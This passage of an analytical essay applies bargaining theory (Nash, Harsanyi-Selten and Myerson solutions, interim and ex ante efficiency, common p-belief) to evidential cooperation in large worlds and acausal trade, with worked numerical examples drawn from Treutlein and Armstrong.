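Treutlein uses the same weights for ECL. In one of his examples with many agents, each agent expects three quarters of the others to be type 1 and one quarter to be type 2, whatever its own type. Each agent divides one unit of resources between the two types' aims, with diminishing returns. If all agents spend a share $s$ on type 2, the utilities are $\sqrt{1-s}$ for type 1 and $\sqrt{s}$ for type 2, on a scale where 1 is what a type would get if everyone worked only for it. The efficient compromises therefore lie on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. Without a compromise, each agent works for its own type, and the utilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

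Treutlein maximises $(x_1 - 0.75)^{3/4}(x_2 - 0.25)^{1/4}$ on this circle. The last row of the table shows the result with equal exponents.

| Weights | Utility of type 1 | Utility of type 2 | Share of its resources that each agent spends on type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probabilities (3/4 and 1/4) | 0.92 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Equal | 0.88 | 0.48 | 23% |

Type 2 gains 0.14 from the compromise with prior weights and 0.23 with equal weights, so the choice matters a lot to it.

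The case for prior weights is stronger here than in the laptop example, where only one of the supplier's two types is real. In a large population both types exist, with three agents of type 1 for every agent of type 2. Nash's original product, written with one factor per agent, would contain three type 1 factors for every type 2 factor and have the same maximum as Treutlein's. Type 2 has a lower weight because it has fewer members, and each member counts equally. Treutlein makes a similar point about fairness, that a type with a higher prior probability can expect to occupy more universes.

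Equal weights would also make the outcome depend on how finely someone describes the types. If we split type 1 into three equal groups with the same values but suns of different colours, and give all four resulting types the same weight, the solution moves from (0.88, 0.48) to (0.92, 0.39). Yet nothing that anyone cares about has changed.

On the other hand, type 2 already starts from only 0.25 because few agents work for it, and prior weights, used as exponents, then reduce its share of the gains as well. With prior weights, agents of type 2 spend 85% of their resources on type 1. This is 21% of the whole population's resources, and they get back only 11%. With equal weights, they give 19% and get back 17%. Because of diminishing returns, both deals leave them better off than no deal, but an agent of type 2 could reasonably call the first one lopsided.

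Counting agents still seems easier to defend than counting types, because a type is only a description of the agents who gain or lose. Treutlein acknowledges that other standards of fairness might lead to different weights. He also notes that Harsanyi and Selten's proof covers two players and does not apply directly to his model, and that he found no result that was more relevant. So in ECL, the case for prior weights rests on arguments like the one about coloured suns rather than on a theorem.

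### Myerson's solution

Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's solution in another way. His solutions form the smallest set that satisfies three axioms, called random dictatorship, extension and probability invariance. Salamanca, in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, uses the sale of an object to explain the idea behind the first two axioms.

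Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller and 10 dollars to the buyer, and both know this. If the seller could make a final offer, she would ask for 10 dollars, and if the buyer could, he would offer nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer gives each an average gain of 5 dollars. Trading at a price of 5 dollars gives the same gains, and is also Nash's solution.

Now suppose that only the seller knows the object's quality. If the quality is high, the object is worth 5 to her and 10 to the buyer. If it is low, the object is worth nothing to her and 5 to him. He thinks the quality is high with probability 2/5, so on average the object is worth 7 to him. A seller who could dictate terms has two attractive plans:

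- She asks for 7 whatever the quality. She gains 2 if it is high and 7 if it is low.
- She reports the quality and asks for the object's full value to the buyer, but if she reports high quality, the trade goes ahead only half the time. She gains 2.50 if the quality is high and 5 if it is low. A seller of a low-quality object has no reason to lie, because half a chance of 10 is also worth 5.

A high-quality seller prefers the second plan and a low-quality seller prefers the first, but they can't each demand the plan they prefer. If only low-quality sellers asked for 7, the buyer would infer that the object was worth 5 to him and refuse. The seller's choice must not reveal her type, so she has to choose a plan that balances the interests of her actual type with those of the other type the buyer thinks she might be.

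Myerson argued in 1983 that both types of seller should demand the second plan. The buyer has no reason to refuse it, whatever he infers about the quality, and no other incentive-compatible plan is better for one type without being worse for the other. Myerson called a plan with these two properties a strong solution.

Under the random-dictatorship axiom, if both sides have a strong solution and a coin toss between the two is efficient, the coin toss is a solution to the bargaining problem. In this sale, the buyer has no private information, so his strong solution is his best plan. He offers a price of 0, only a low-quality seller accepts, and he gains 3 on average. If he offered 5, both types would accept and he would gain only 2. A coin toss between the buyer's plan and the seller's gives average gains of 1.25 to a high-quality seller, 2.50 to a low-quality seller and 1.50 to the buyer.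 No plan that keeps the seller honest would make one of these three better off without making another worse off, so the axiom applies.

The coin toss is often inefficient. Salamanca returns to the sale in which both know the object's value and adds a 60% tax on whatever the seller receives above 5. If the seller dictates a price of 10, she keeps only 7. The coin toss then gives her an average of 3.50 and the buyer 5, whereas trading at a price of 5 would give each of them 5. The extension axiom addresses this with a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without the tax, the coin toss gives 5 to each. The tax removes some outcomes but not this one, so (5, 5) should remain the solution.

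Adding imaginary options is harder when agents have private information, because a new option may change what each type is tempted to claim. Myerson's method uses virtual utility, which adjusts a type's utility to account for other types' temptation to imitate it. In the sale with hidden quality, if the high-quality seller is to trade more often, the buyer must pay her more. He must then also pay the low-quality seller more, or she will claim to have high quality. At the solution above, this extra payment raises the high-quality seller's virtual valuation of the object from 5 to 10. The object is also worth 10 to the buyer, so no virtual utility is lost when such trades fail, as they do three times in four. A low-quality object, which has probability 3/5, creates a virtual gain of 5, so the average gain is 3 and each side gets 1.50. All of Myerson's solutions are efficient and equitable in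 virtual utility, for some choice of virtual utility scales.

In the laptop example, nobody needs an incentive to be honest, because the hardware will eventually be visible. Virtual utility is then utility multiplied by a weight for each type. Myerson's solution, as de Clippel and colleagues adapt it to this setting, pays the supplier 3.5 million for an old chip and 4.5 million for a new one. Each payment is a third of the average profit with that chip, and this is the same contract that removed the supplier's risk earlier.

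We can check that the contract is a solution by weighting the supplier's utility so that, at the proposed division, a small transfer of money leaves the weighted total unchanged. We then suppose that the two sides could transfer utility at that rate without limit, and we split the total equally in each case. A manufacturer with old components would get 7.75 if the chip is old and 8.25 if it is new, an average of 8. The contract gives it 8.5 and 7.5, which also average 8. The averages match for the other three types too.

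The third axiom, probability invariance, requires the solution to stay the same when an agent's probabilities and utilities change but their products do not. Expected utility is the sum of these products, so it is unchanged if, for example, we double the probability that an agent assigns to some case and halve its utilities in that case. De Clippel and colleagues use this axiom to drop the assumption of a common prior. They convert a problem in which the agents have different priors into an equivalent one with a uniform common prior and rescaled utilities. Harsanyi and Selten's formula needs a common prior because its exponents are the prior probabilities, so agents with different priors would calculate different solutions.

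### Which solution does bargaining reach?

De Clippel and colleagues also study a simple bargaining game. Each side proposes a contingent contract. After seeing both proposals, each privately decides whether to be conciliatory or aggressive. If both are conciliatory, the two contracts are equally likely to take effect. If only one is aggressive, either its contract takes effect or, with some probability, the talks break down. If both are aggressive, there is no agreement. They focus on equilibria in which both sides are conciliatory. With complete information, the agreement in these equilibria approaches Nash's solution as the risk of breakdown shrinks to zero.

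With incomplete information, there are always equilibria that approach an efficient contract. If the feasible sets are smooth and meet a mild condition at their edges, any efficient contract that the equilibria approach is a Myerson solution. Harsanyi and Selten's solution would pay the supplier 4 million in every case, which this result rules out.

Some equilibria also approach inefficient contracts, including the case-by-case Nash contract, but these equilibria depend on strange beliefs. Suppose that each side has two types, and the supplier unexpectedly proposes a contract that every type would prefer, on average, to the case-by-case one. To deter this proposal, the manufacturer must respond aggressively whether its components are old or new. That is rational only if the two types of manufacturer draw opposite conclusions about the chip from the same proposal. De Clippel and colleagues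 exclude such beliefs by requiring an agent to infer the same thing from an unexpected offer whatever its own type (after restating the problem, if necessary, so that types are independent). Under similar conditions on the feasible sets, this leaves only efficient contracts, and therefore only Myerson's solutions. De Clippel and colleagues also prove that equilibria meeting this requirement exist for a large class of problems with two types on each side, but leave open whether they exist with more types.

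In a related result, *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (2024) shows that when agents offer each other whole mechanisms and each side has two possible types, every type gets at least its "random monopoly" payoff in any equilibrium. This is roughly the payoff the type would expect under random dictatorship, where chance picks one side to dictate the mechanism.

Salamanca extends the approach to more than two agents. A randomly chosen member of the group dictates the terms, but the others can refuse and make their own agreement without the dictator. The same procedure, applied to the smallest groups first and then to larger ones, determines what they would get from that agreement. For two agents, the result is Myerson's solution. With complete information and freely transferable utility, it is the Shapley value, a standard rule that gives each agent its average contribution to the groups it could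 join.

### When only an agent knows its own disagreement point

In complete-information bargaining, an agent with a better alternative to agreement usually gets better terms. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) shows that this can fail when only the agent knows how good its alternative is. In the paper's example, two players must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Compared with a player who enjoys risk, a risk-averse player finds the sure 25 cents more attractive relative to a lottery for the dollar. Under complete information, all the standard solutions give the more risk-averse player a larger chance of the dollar. If risk attitudes are private, but both players are known to prefer a fair coin toss to 25 cents, any symmetric mechanism that always reaches an efficient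 agreement must use the fair coin toss.

The result is easy to explain if the players' disagreement payoffs are independent. An efficient mechanism never ends in disagreement, so a player's disagreement payoff affects only what the player claims. If some claim led to a better lottery, every type would make it. Van Damme and Lang prove that the result also holds for correlated payoffs, provided that the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line and every combination of types is possible. If the efficient outcomes don't lie on a straight line, the result still holds when one player has at most two types, but it can fail when both have three.

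Their counterexample also casts doubt on the axiom about splitting types. Each player is either strong or weak, and a strong player nearly always faces a weak one. With only these two types, no efficient mechanism can favour the strong. Now suppose we split the strong type into two that differ only in name. If both players claim to be strong, the mechanism gives player 1 its best outcome when the names differ and player 2 its best outcome when they match, and both outcomes are efficient. A weak player can expect 7/12 if it is honest but only 1/2 if it pretends to be strong, so the weak stay honest and the mechanism can give the strong 3/4. So names that affect nobody's preferences can change what the players can achieve, which makes it less obvious that the solution should ignore them.

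In the dollar example with independent types, Harsanyi and Selten's solution and Myerson's both depend on risk attitudes, so they sometimes end in disagreement. Van Damme and Lang do not consider disagreement viable if the players can renegotiate, because two players who had just failed to agree would know that they both preferred a coin toss. They also reject maximising the sum of expected utilities before types are known, because it does not treat the different types of one player fairly. They conclude that no good solution yet exists for agents with private information and limited power to commit.

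### Agents who never exchange messages

In ECL, an agent's action can depend on its own type but not on the types of the agents it helps, because it never learns them. It therefore cannot apply Nash's solution case by case or carry out a contingent contract. It can only choose a policy for its own type and judge the result by each type's expected gain. Harsanyi and Selten's solution can work with just these gains.

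The absence of messages also removes some of the difficulties. Agents don't report their types, so they need no incentive to report honestly. They also can't renegotiate, so van Damme and Lang's objection to inefficient solutions has little force. But much of the support for Myerson's solution disappears too. The seller had to consider what the buyer would infer from her demand, and the equilibria of de Clippel and colleagues depend on how agents react to unexpected offers. In ECL, agents make no demands or offers from which others could infer anything.

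Myerson's solution would still have the advantage of not requiring a common prior. But a problem can have several such solutions, and agents who cannot communicate have no way to settle on one. Harsanyi and Selten's weighted product has a single maximum whenever the feasible set is convex and everyone can gain, so agents who share a prior and a list of types will all find the same outcome. Their solution therefore seems the better choice for ECL, even though its axioms do not cover problems with many players or dependent types.

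Choosing the wrong weights may not reduce utilities much. In Treutlein's example, if each type uses the weights that favour it (the prior probabilities for type 1 and equal weights for type 2), their utilities are about 0.91 and 0.41. This outcome is slightly inefficient because the types use different weights, but raising both utilities by about 0.1% would make it efficient. Both types do much better than without a compromise, when they would get 0.75 and 0.25.

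## Whose beliefs should the terms rest on, and at what moment?

In the examples so far, each type judged a compromise by what it expected once it knew its own values and resources. An agent could instead judge the compromise as if it did not know them yet, and might then accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose two agents are equally likely to be the one that receives 10 units of a resource, and an agent's utility is the square root of what it holds. If the winner keeps everything, each agent's expected utility is ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each is certain of √5 ≈ 2.24, so both want the agreement. But once the winner knows it has won, it refuses to share, because keeping everything gives it √10 ≈ 3.16 instead of 2.24.

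### Three kinds of efficiency

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, studied decision rules, which specify an outcome for every combination of types. Agents can evaluate such a rule at three stages:

- Ex ante, no agent knows its own type yet. A rule is ex ante efficient if no other rule raises one agent's expected utility without lowering another's.
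- At the interim stage, each agent knows only its own type. A rule is interim efficient if no other rule is better for one type without being worse for another. This counts all the types an agent might have had, as well as the one it has.
- Ex post, everyone knows all the types. A rule is ex post efficient if, for every combination of types, no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for another.

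Holmstrom and Myerson define six concepts, because at each stage one can consider either all rules or only those that give agents no reason to lie about their types.

If we ignore lying, ex ante efficiency implies interim efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency. Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2002), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, write an agent's ex ante utility as the average of its interim utilities, weighted by the prior probability of each type. A change that helps some types and harms none therefore raises ex ante utility, so a rule that is ex ante efficient is also interim efficient. The second implication holds for a similar reason. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) gives the example of a plan that sometimes leaves two workers wanting to trade what they received. Building the trade into the plan would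 make them better off on average, so the plan was not interim efficient.

The reverse implications fail, as the three laptop contracts show. The manufacturer expects 8 million dollars under each of them, whichever components it has.

| Contract | Supplier's expected utility before it knows its chip | Efficient at which stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, case by case | 1.992 | Ex post only |
| Myerson | 1.996 | Interim and ex post |
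| Harsanyi and Selten | 2.000 | All three |

Harsanyi and Selten's contract always pays the supplier 4 million, while Myerson's pays 3.5 or 4.5 million. The supplier prefers Harsanyi and Selten's contract before it knows which chip it has, but prefers Myerson's once it knows it has a new chip.

*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains the gap between ex ante and ex post efficiency by the weights placed on the agents' utilities. An ex ante efficient rule maximises the same weighted sum in every case, whereas an ex post efficient rule may use different weights in different cases. Suppose the winner of the 10 units keeps 8 and gives away 2. This is ex post efficient because it maximises a sum in which the winner's utility counts twice as much as the loser's. But the double weight goes to whichever agent wins, and each agent expects only ½(√8 + √2) ≈ 2.12 beforehand,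 less than the 2.24 from equal sharing. Under an interim efficient rule, each agent's weight can depend on that agent's own type but not on the other agents' types.

### Rules that survive a vote

The winner refuses to share because sharing makes it worse off. But Holmstrom and Myerson found that agents may unanimously reject even a rule that is efficient among all the rules that give them an incentive to be honest.

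To see how this can happen, suppose two agents must choose one of three plans. Each agent is mild or strong with equal probability, independently of the other, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, mild | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent, strong | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Second agent, mild | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second agent, strong | 0 | 4 | −8 |

One rule selects plan A if both agents are mild, plan C if only the first is strong, and plan B if the second is strong. It maximises the sum of their utilities in all four cases, and neither agent gains by lying. A mild second agent comes closest to gaining. It gets 2 or 0 with equal probability if it is honest and always gets 1 if it claims to be strong, so its expected utility is 1 either way.

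Now someone proposes replacing the rule with plan A, and the proposal passes if both agents vote for it. Mild agents vote for it, since plan A is their favourite, and strong agents vote against it. If both are mild, they drop the rule, which does no harm because the rule would have selected plan A anyway. But suppose the first agent is strong and the second is mild. The proposal fails, and the second agent, having voted for it, can infer that the first is strong. It now knows that honesty will lead to plan C, so it claims to be strong and gets plan B. The vote therefore leaves the first agent with 4 instead of 9.

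A rule is durable if it can resist unanimous rejection of this kind, and Holmstrom and Myerson proved that some efficient rules are durable. In Čopič's (2017) *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, a rule is efficient if the agents can never have common knowledge that they would all agree to replace it with another feasible rule. In the example, two mild agents both prefer plan A, but before the vote neither knows that the other does.

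Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, argues that agents can achieve whatever efficiency their incentives allow if they choose a procedure before they see their private information, but that choosing it afterwards may add restrictions.

An agent in ECL may learn more about its own position and reconsider the compromise. Treutlein excludes this by treating ECL as a single decision. He assumes that agents can commit themselves to the compromise, or that they never learn enough about their situation to want to change it. If neither is true, a civilisation that joins while unsure of its resources and then finds that it is rich will be tempted to go back on the compromise.

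### Deals made before anyone has values

Some agreements are made ex ante. Forges and colleagues mention insurance and contracts between firms to cooperate on research. Civilisations cannot agree before they know their values, because by the time they can think about a compromise, they already want something. They can only reason as if they didn't know their values. This is a form of updateless reasoning, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, even if those facts now make the policy worse for the agent. Lukas Gloor, who wrote an early introduction to ECL, discussed such a deal as an "updateless compromise".

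Such a compromise can include agents who have nothing to offer. Suppose half of all civilisations have 10 units each and the other half have none, and the two halves have different values. A rich civilisation that knows its position gains nothing from helping the poor ones, because they can't help it in return. But if it reasons as if it might have been poor, it has the same reason to share as the two agents had before the draw.

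The argument for updateless reasoning is that it does better on average. Averaged over both outcomes of the draw, agents who keep to the agreement get 2.24, while agents who refuse when they win get 1.58. An agent would have bound itself in advance if it could, and it seems odd that it should do worse only because it couldn't. The approach also makes the terms simple, because everyone maximises one joint utility function and so applies the same weights, as Pareto optimality requires in Treutlein's model.

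Stuart Armstrong deliberately leaves such deals out of his model of acausal trade. He asks why an agent would accept a deal that gives it nothing when it accepts, and how agents could come to share a prior. The deal would also include agents that don't exist, and he wonders how much effort everyone must make to exclude the logically impossible ones. In ordinary ECL, an agent expects real agents to help it in return. The winner who shares gets no such help, and only knows that it would have been helped if it had lost.

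Another problem is that if chance determines what an agent wants, the agent has to average the utilities of different value systems, which have no common scale. The lottery avoids this because winning and losing affect the same agent with the same utility function. In Treutlein's example, three quarters of agents are type 1 and one quarter are type 2. An agent that did not know its type would maximise $\tfrac{3}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two types' utilities. The table shows what happens if we first multiply type 2's utility by a constant, with the last two columns on the original scale.

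| Type 2's utility multiplied by | Share of resources spent on type 2 | Utility of type 1 | Utility of type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.55 |

All three scales describe the same preferences. Without a compromise, type 2 would get 0.25, so it would do better to stay out in the first row. Nash's product avoids the problem because rescaling a type's utility does not change the outcome.

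Treutlein uses interim utilities for a different reason. They allow types to have different beliefs, which he considers an important feature of ECL. He leaves open whether agents should in principle update on their own type.

Interim gains seem the safer basis for agents with different values, since they require neither a common scale nor a duty to agents who might have existed. But a civilisation may not yet know how rich it will become or what it will value after more reflection, and in those respects it is still at the ex ante stage. It can agree to share risks for the same reasons people buy insurance, provided it will keep the agreement later.

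### Agents with different priors

Ex ante comparisons need a common prior, because without one agents have no agreed lottery over types. Interim gains don't need a common prior. The earlier condition for when a compromise benefits a type in a large population uses only that type's own beliefs, so it applies wherever those beliefs come from.

Suppose there are three types arranged in a circle, in the order 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. Agents of each type think that 30% of other agents share their type, 50% are of the next type and 20% are of the remaining one.

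No common prior fits these beliefs if agents are interchangeable. Under such a prior, the probability that the first agent is type 1 and the second is type 2 must equal the probability that the first is type 2 and the second is type 1. So $0.5\,p(1) = 0.2\,p(2)$, which makes type 2 two and a half times as common as type 1. By the same reasoning, type 3 is two and a half times as common as type 2, and type 1 is two and a half times as common as type 3, but these three ratios cannot all hold.

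Each type can still calculate its gains. Suppose an agent that compromises loses one unit for its own type and provides two units for each of the other types. Every type then expects a gain of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for each other agent in the population and a loss of only 0.3. But the types no longer agree on the weights in Harsanyi and Selten's product. If each type used its own estimates, type 1 would give type 2 a weight of 0.5 while type 2 gave itself 0.3, and they would aim for different compromises.

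Even if every type expects to gain, some may lose. Suppose each agent gives up 1 unit to provide 0.8 for the type before its own. Every type expects to receive 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each other agent and to lose 0.3, so all three accept, even though the scheme wastes a fifth of what they give up. Whatever the true proportions are, the three types' gains add up to −0.2, so at least one type loses.

A common prior would prevent this in a large population. If two agents are drawn at random, the second is at least as likely to be of the first's type as of the next type. If their beliefs come from one prior, the three types can't all think the next type is more likely than their own, so at least one would expect to lose from the scheme and refuse. Without a common prior, every type would accept a compromise that offers it an interim gain, but that doesn't show the compromise is good for all of them.

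### Less than common knowledge

Treutlein also assumes that the whole model, including the prior, is common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied a weaker condition, common $p$-belief. An agent $p$-believes an event if the agent assigns it a probability of at least $p$. An event is common $p$-belief if everyone $p$-believes it, everyone $p$-believes that everyone $p$-believes it, and so on.

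To check this without going through infinitely many levels, it is enough to find an event that everyone $p$-believes whenever it occurs, and that leads everyone to $p$-believe the fact in question. For example, suppose everyone hears an announcement, and whenever this happens, each person is at least 95% sure that everyone heard it. If they all trust the announcement completely, its content is common 0.95-belief.

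*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) considers an equilibrium under common knowledge in which each player would lose by changing its action alone. It shows that if the payoffs are very likely to be common $p$-belief for a $p$ close to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players nearly always act the same way as they would under common knowledge. The players don't need a common prior for this.

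In some games, a much lower $p$ is enough. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, describes one in which two players get 9 each if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone loses 10, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets 0. Cooperating is worthwhile for a player who believes there is at least a 10/19 (about 0.53) chance that the other will cooperate. The two can therefore cooperate whenever it is common 0.53-belief that these are the payoffs.

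Many rounds of confirmation do not guarantee even this much. In the email game, which Oyama also covers, the first player has a reason never to cooperate with small probability $\varepsilon$, and only the first player knows whether they have it. If they don't, their computer sends a message, the second player's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon$, and a lost message ends the exchange.

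Suppose the players have the payoffs from Morris's game. If the second player receives no message, either the first player has a reason not to cooperate or the first message failed. The former is slightly more likely, with probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, so the second player does not cooperate. If the first player sends a message and gets no reply, the message is slightly more likely to have failed than the reply. The first player therefore expects the second not to cooperate, and does not cooperate either. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so they never cooperate.

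If neither player had learned anything, each would have assigned probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the normal payoffs and known that the other did too, so they could have cooperated. As Morris points out, better information can reduce common $p$-belief. Civilisations in ECL exchange no messages, but each learns different facts about its own part of the universe. They might coordinate more easily if they ignored local evidence and relied on what any civilisation could work out. This is another argument for a kind of updateless reasoning, and it doesn't require them to ignore their own values.

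Morris found that his results about equilibria do not need a common prior, but that limiting disagreement does. If two agents have a common prior, and it is common $p$-belief that they disagree about the expected value of some quantity between 0 and 1, their estimates can differ by at most $2(1-p)$. For $p = 0.95$, this is 0.1. Without a common prior there is no such limit, and agents like the three types in the circle could go on disagreeing even if they knew each other's beliefs exactly.

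It is not clear how much of this applies to ECL. The theorem about equilibria concerns players who treat the others' actions as independent of their own. Such players never cooperate in Treutlein's model, whatever they believe about each other. Nobody has proved a corresponding theorem for agents who reason evidentially. Treutlein is unsure how far ECL breaks down without common knowledge, and suggests common $p$-belief as a topic for future work.

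He does note that Nash's solution changes continuously with the feasible set and the disagreement point, so small errors about either change the terms only slightly. But this does not cover errors about what others believe, which caused the trouble in the email game. ECL may be less fragile than that game, because with additively separable utilities an agent needs only enough cooperation on average and doesn't lose everything if one partner fails to cooperate. A proof would have to show that doubts about others' beliefs do not make cooperation unravel from one type to the next.

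## How much do the gains shrink when a cooperator is uncertain?

Even if doubts about the others don't make a compromise unravel, they can make it much less valuable. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this in 2017 with two agents who mirror each other and cannot communicate. Each can raise the other's utility by giving up some of its own. An agent that has already given $x$ units loses utility at a rate of $x$ per additional unit, so giving $x$ units reduces its own utility by $x^2/2$ in total.

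If both agents are certain to exist, each should give 1 unit, because each would lose more by giving extra than it would get back. Each loses 0.5 by giving and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability $q$. If both give $x$, each expects a gain of $qx - x^2/2$, which is largest when $x = q$. So each gives $q$, loses $q^2/2$ by giving it, and expects $q^2$ in return, for an expected gain of $q^2/2$.

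| Probability that the other exists | Amount given | Cost | Expected return | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability divides the gain by four, which Armstrong called a "double decrease". The other agent is less likely to be there, and if it is, it gives less because it has the same doubt about its partner. Giving less is still the right response, because if both kept giving 1 unit when $q$ is 0.5, each would lose 0.5 and expect 0.5 in return, for no net gain.

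### Which probability matters

Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* also covers agents whose chances of existing are unequal or dependent. An agent should consider how likely the other is to exist, given that it exists itself. If two civilisations can only arise together, this probability is 1, and each still gains 0.5 however unlikely the pair was. If the existence of one rules out the other, neither can gain from trade.

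The double decrease disappears if the agents follow terms set before any of them existed. Armstrong imagines a disembodied negotiator for each utility function, who weights each function by the probability that its agent will exist. If both probabilities are $q$, any agent that comes to exist gives a full unit. Each negotiator expects to receive $q$ and lose $q/2$, for a net gain of $q/2$, which is proportional to $q$. But an agent that actually exists loses 0.5 for certain and expects only $q$ in return. When $q$ is below 0.5, it would rather break the deal, like the winner who refuses to share the 10 units.

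Unequal probabilities create a similar problem. Suppose Alice certainly exists, Bob exists with probability 0.4, and whoever exists gives equal weight to both utilities. Alice gives Bob only 0.4, because he may not exist. Bob, if he exists, knows that Alice does too, so he gives her 1. Giving 1 lowers his own utility by 0.5 and he receives only 0.4, so he loses 0.1 overall. Armstrong notes that agents who join only if they gain will refuse terms like these, which shrinks trade further. Both could still gain under other terms. If each gave 0.4, Alice would expect to gain 0.08 and Bob, if he exists, would gain 0.32.

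### Fewer partners or less certain ones

Losing partners is less harmful if everyone knows about it. Suppose an agent has ten partners who certainly exist, and helping each one is a separate task with the same rising cost as before. The agent gives 1 unit to each and gains 0.5 from each exchange, or 5 in all. With five certain partners, it gains 2.5, half as much.

If there are instead ten possible partners, each of which exists with probability 0.5, the agent again expects five to exist. But it gains only 0.125 from each possible exchange, or 1.25 in all. It has to spread its help over ten sets of values, and on average half of that help goes to values nobody holds.

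A known loss of partners reduces the gains more when contributions reinforce one another. Suppose each agent can work on a project that benefits all $n$ partners at once, with the same rising cost. The work is worth continuing until the next unit costs $n$. Each agent bears a total cost of $n^2/2$ and receives $n$ units from each of $n$ partners, for a net gain of $n^2/2$. With ten certain partners the gain is 50, and with five it is 12.5. Halving the number of partners therefore divides the gain by four, even without any uncertainty.

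Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes public goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Each person may care more about private goods. Everyone can then be better off if they all fund the shared goods, even though each would do better by spending only on themselves. Cooperators who share some values can therefore gain far more than Armstrong's pair, but they also lose more when the network shrinks.

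### When each type thinks it is the common one

Armstrong's agent is certain to give something up and is unsure only of what it will get in return. As we saw earlier, in a large population, uncertainty that affects both types equally reduces both what agents give up and what they get in return, so it need not cause a double decrease.

How much the gains shrink depends on $q$, the number of agents of the other type that an agent expects for each agent of its own type, counting itself. This is the same $q$ as before, because Armstrong's agent expects one agent with its own values and $q$ with the other values. If an agent in a large population thinks that a share $p$ of the others have its own type, then $q = (1-p)/p$.

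Treutlein considers a population with two types of agents, where agents of both types think that a share $p$ of the others are like themselves, and examines how the gains depend on $p$. Each agent has one unit of resources, and spending $x$ on a type's aims produces $\sqrt{x}$ of utility for that type.

Because the two types are in symmetrical positions, the Nash bargaining solution is the compromise that gives both the same gain and makes it as large as possible. If every agent spends a share $s$ on the other type, each expects, per other agent,

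$$p\sqrt{1-s} + (1-p)\sqrt{s}.$$

The first term comes from agents of its own type and the second from agents of the other type. The sum is largest when $\sqrt{s}/\sqrt{1-s} = (1-p)/p$, and its value is then $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Without a compromise it would be $p$. The proportional gain is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-2p(1-p)}}{p} - 1 = \sqrt{1+q^2} - 1.$$

For small $q$ this is about $q^2/2$, the same as in Armstrong's example.

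| Share of others thought to have one's own type ($p$) | Ratio of the other type to one's own ($q$) | Share of resources spent on the other type | Gain from the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

In the first row, an agent has no idea which type any other agent has, but this doesn't reduce its gains. If it knew that exactly half of the others were of each type, it would agree to the same compromise and gain the same 41%. Since utilities add up, the result depends only on the expected number of agents of each type.

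Most of the fall in the second row comes from the two types' different beliefs about the population, not from the other type's apparent rarity. In the earlier example with prior weights, everyone agreed that three quarters of agents were type 1 and one quarter were type 2, and type 1 gained 23% from the compromise. In the second row, an agent of type 1 has the same belief about the others but gains only 5.4%, because agents of type 2 now think that three quarters of the population are type 2.

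This disagreement makes every concession look less valuable to the type that receives it. When agents of type 1 give something up, type 1 weights the loss by 3/4 because it thinks there are many such agents, while type 2 weights the gain by only 1/4 because it thinks there are few. The same happens when type 2 makes a concession. If both types held the same beliefs, they would weight the loss and the gain equally.

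### Why types might disagree

Agents can disagree in this way even if they start with the same prior. Suppose everyone initially thinks the population is equally likely to be three quarters type 1 or three quarters type 2. An agent that learns it is type 1 then gives the first possibility a probability of 3/4, so it expects its own type to make up 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 62.5% of the others. An agent of type 2 likewise expects 62.5% of the others to be type 2, and the gain falls from 41% to 17%. If every proportion between 0 and 100% is equally likely at the start, each type expects two thirds of the others to share its values, and the gain is 12%.

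Treutlein obtains equal beliefs by making the agents' types independent of one another. In a large population, this amounts to knowing in advance what proportion of agents hold each set of values. The gains therefore shrink when agents don't know how common the values are, but not when they only don't know which agents hold them. Civilisations in ECL know neither. They could keep the full 41% if they didn't treat their own values as evidence about everyone else's, which is another form of the updateless reasoning discussed earlier.

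In a small population, the gains shrink even when types are independent. Treutlein gives an example with three agents, each equally likely to be of either type. An agent is certain of its own type, so it expects two agents of that type, including itself, and one of the other. The ratio is 1/2 and the gain is 12%. With 101 agents the gain is 40%, so the assumption of a large population matters little unless there are also very many types.

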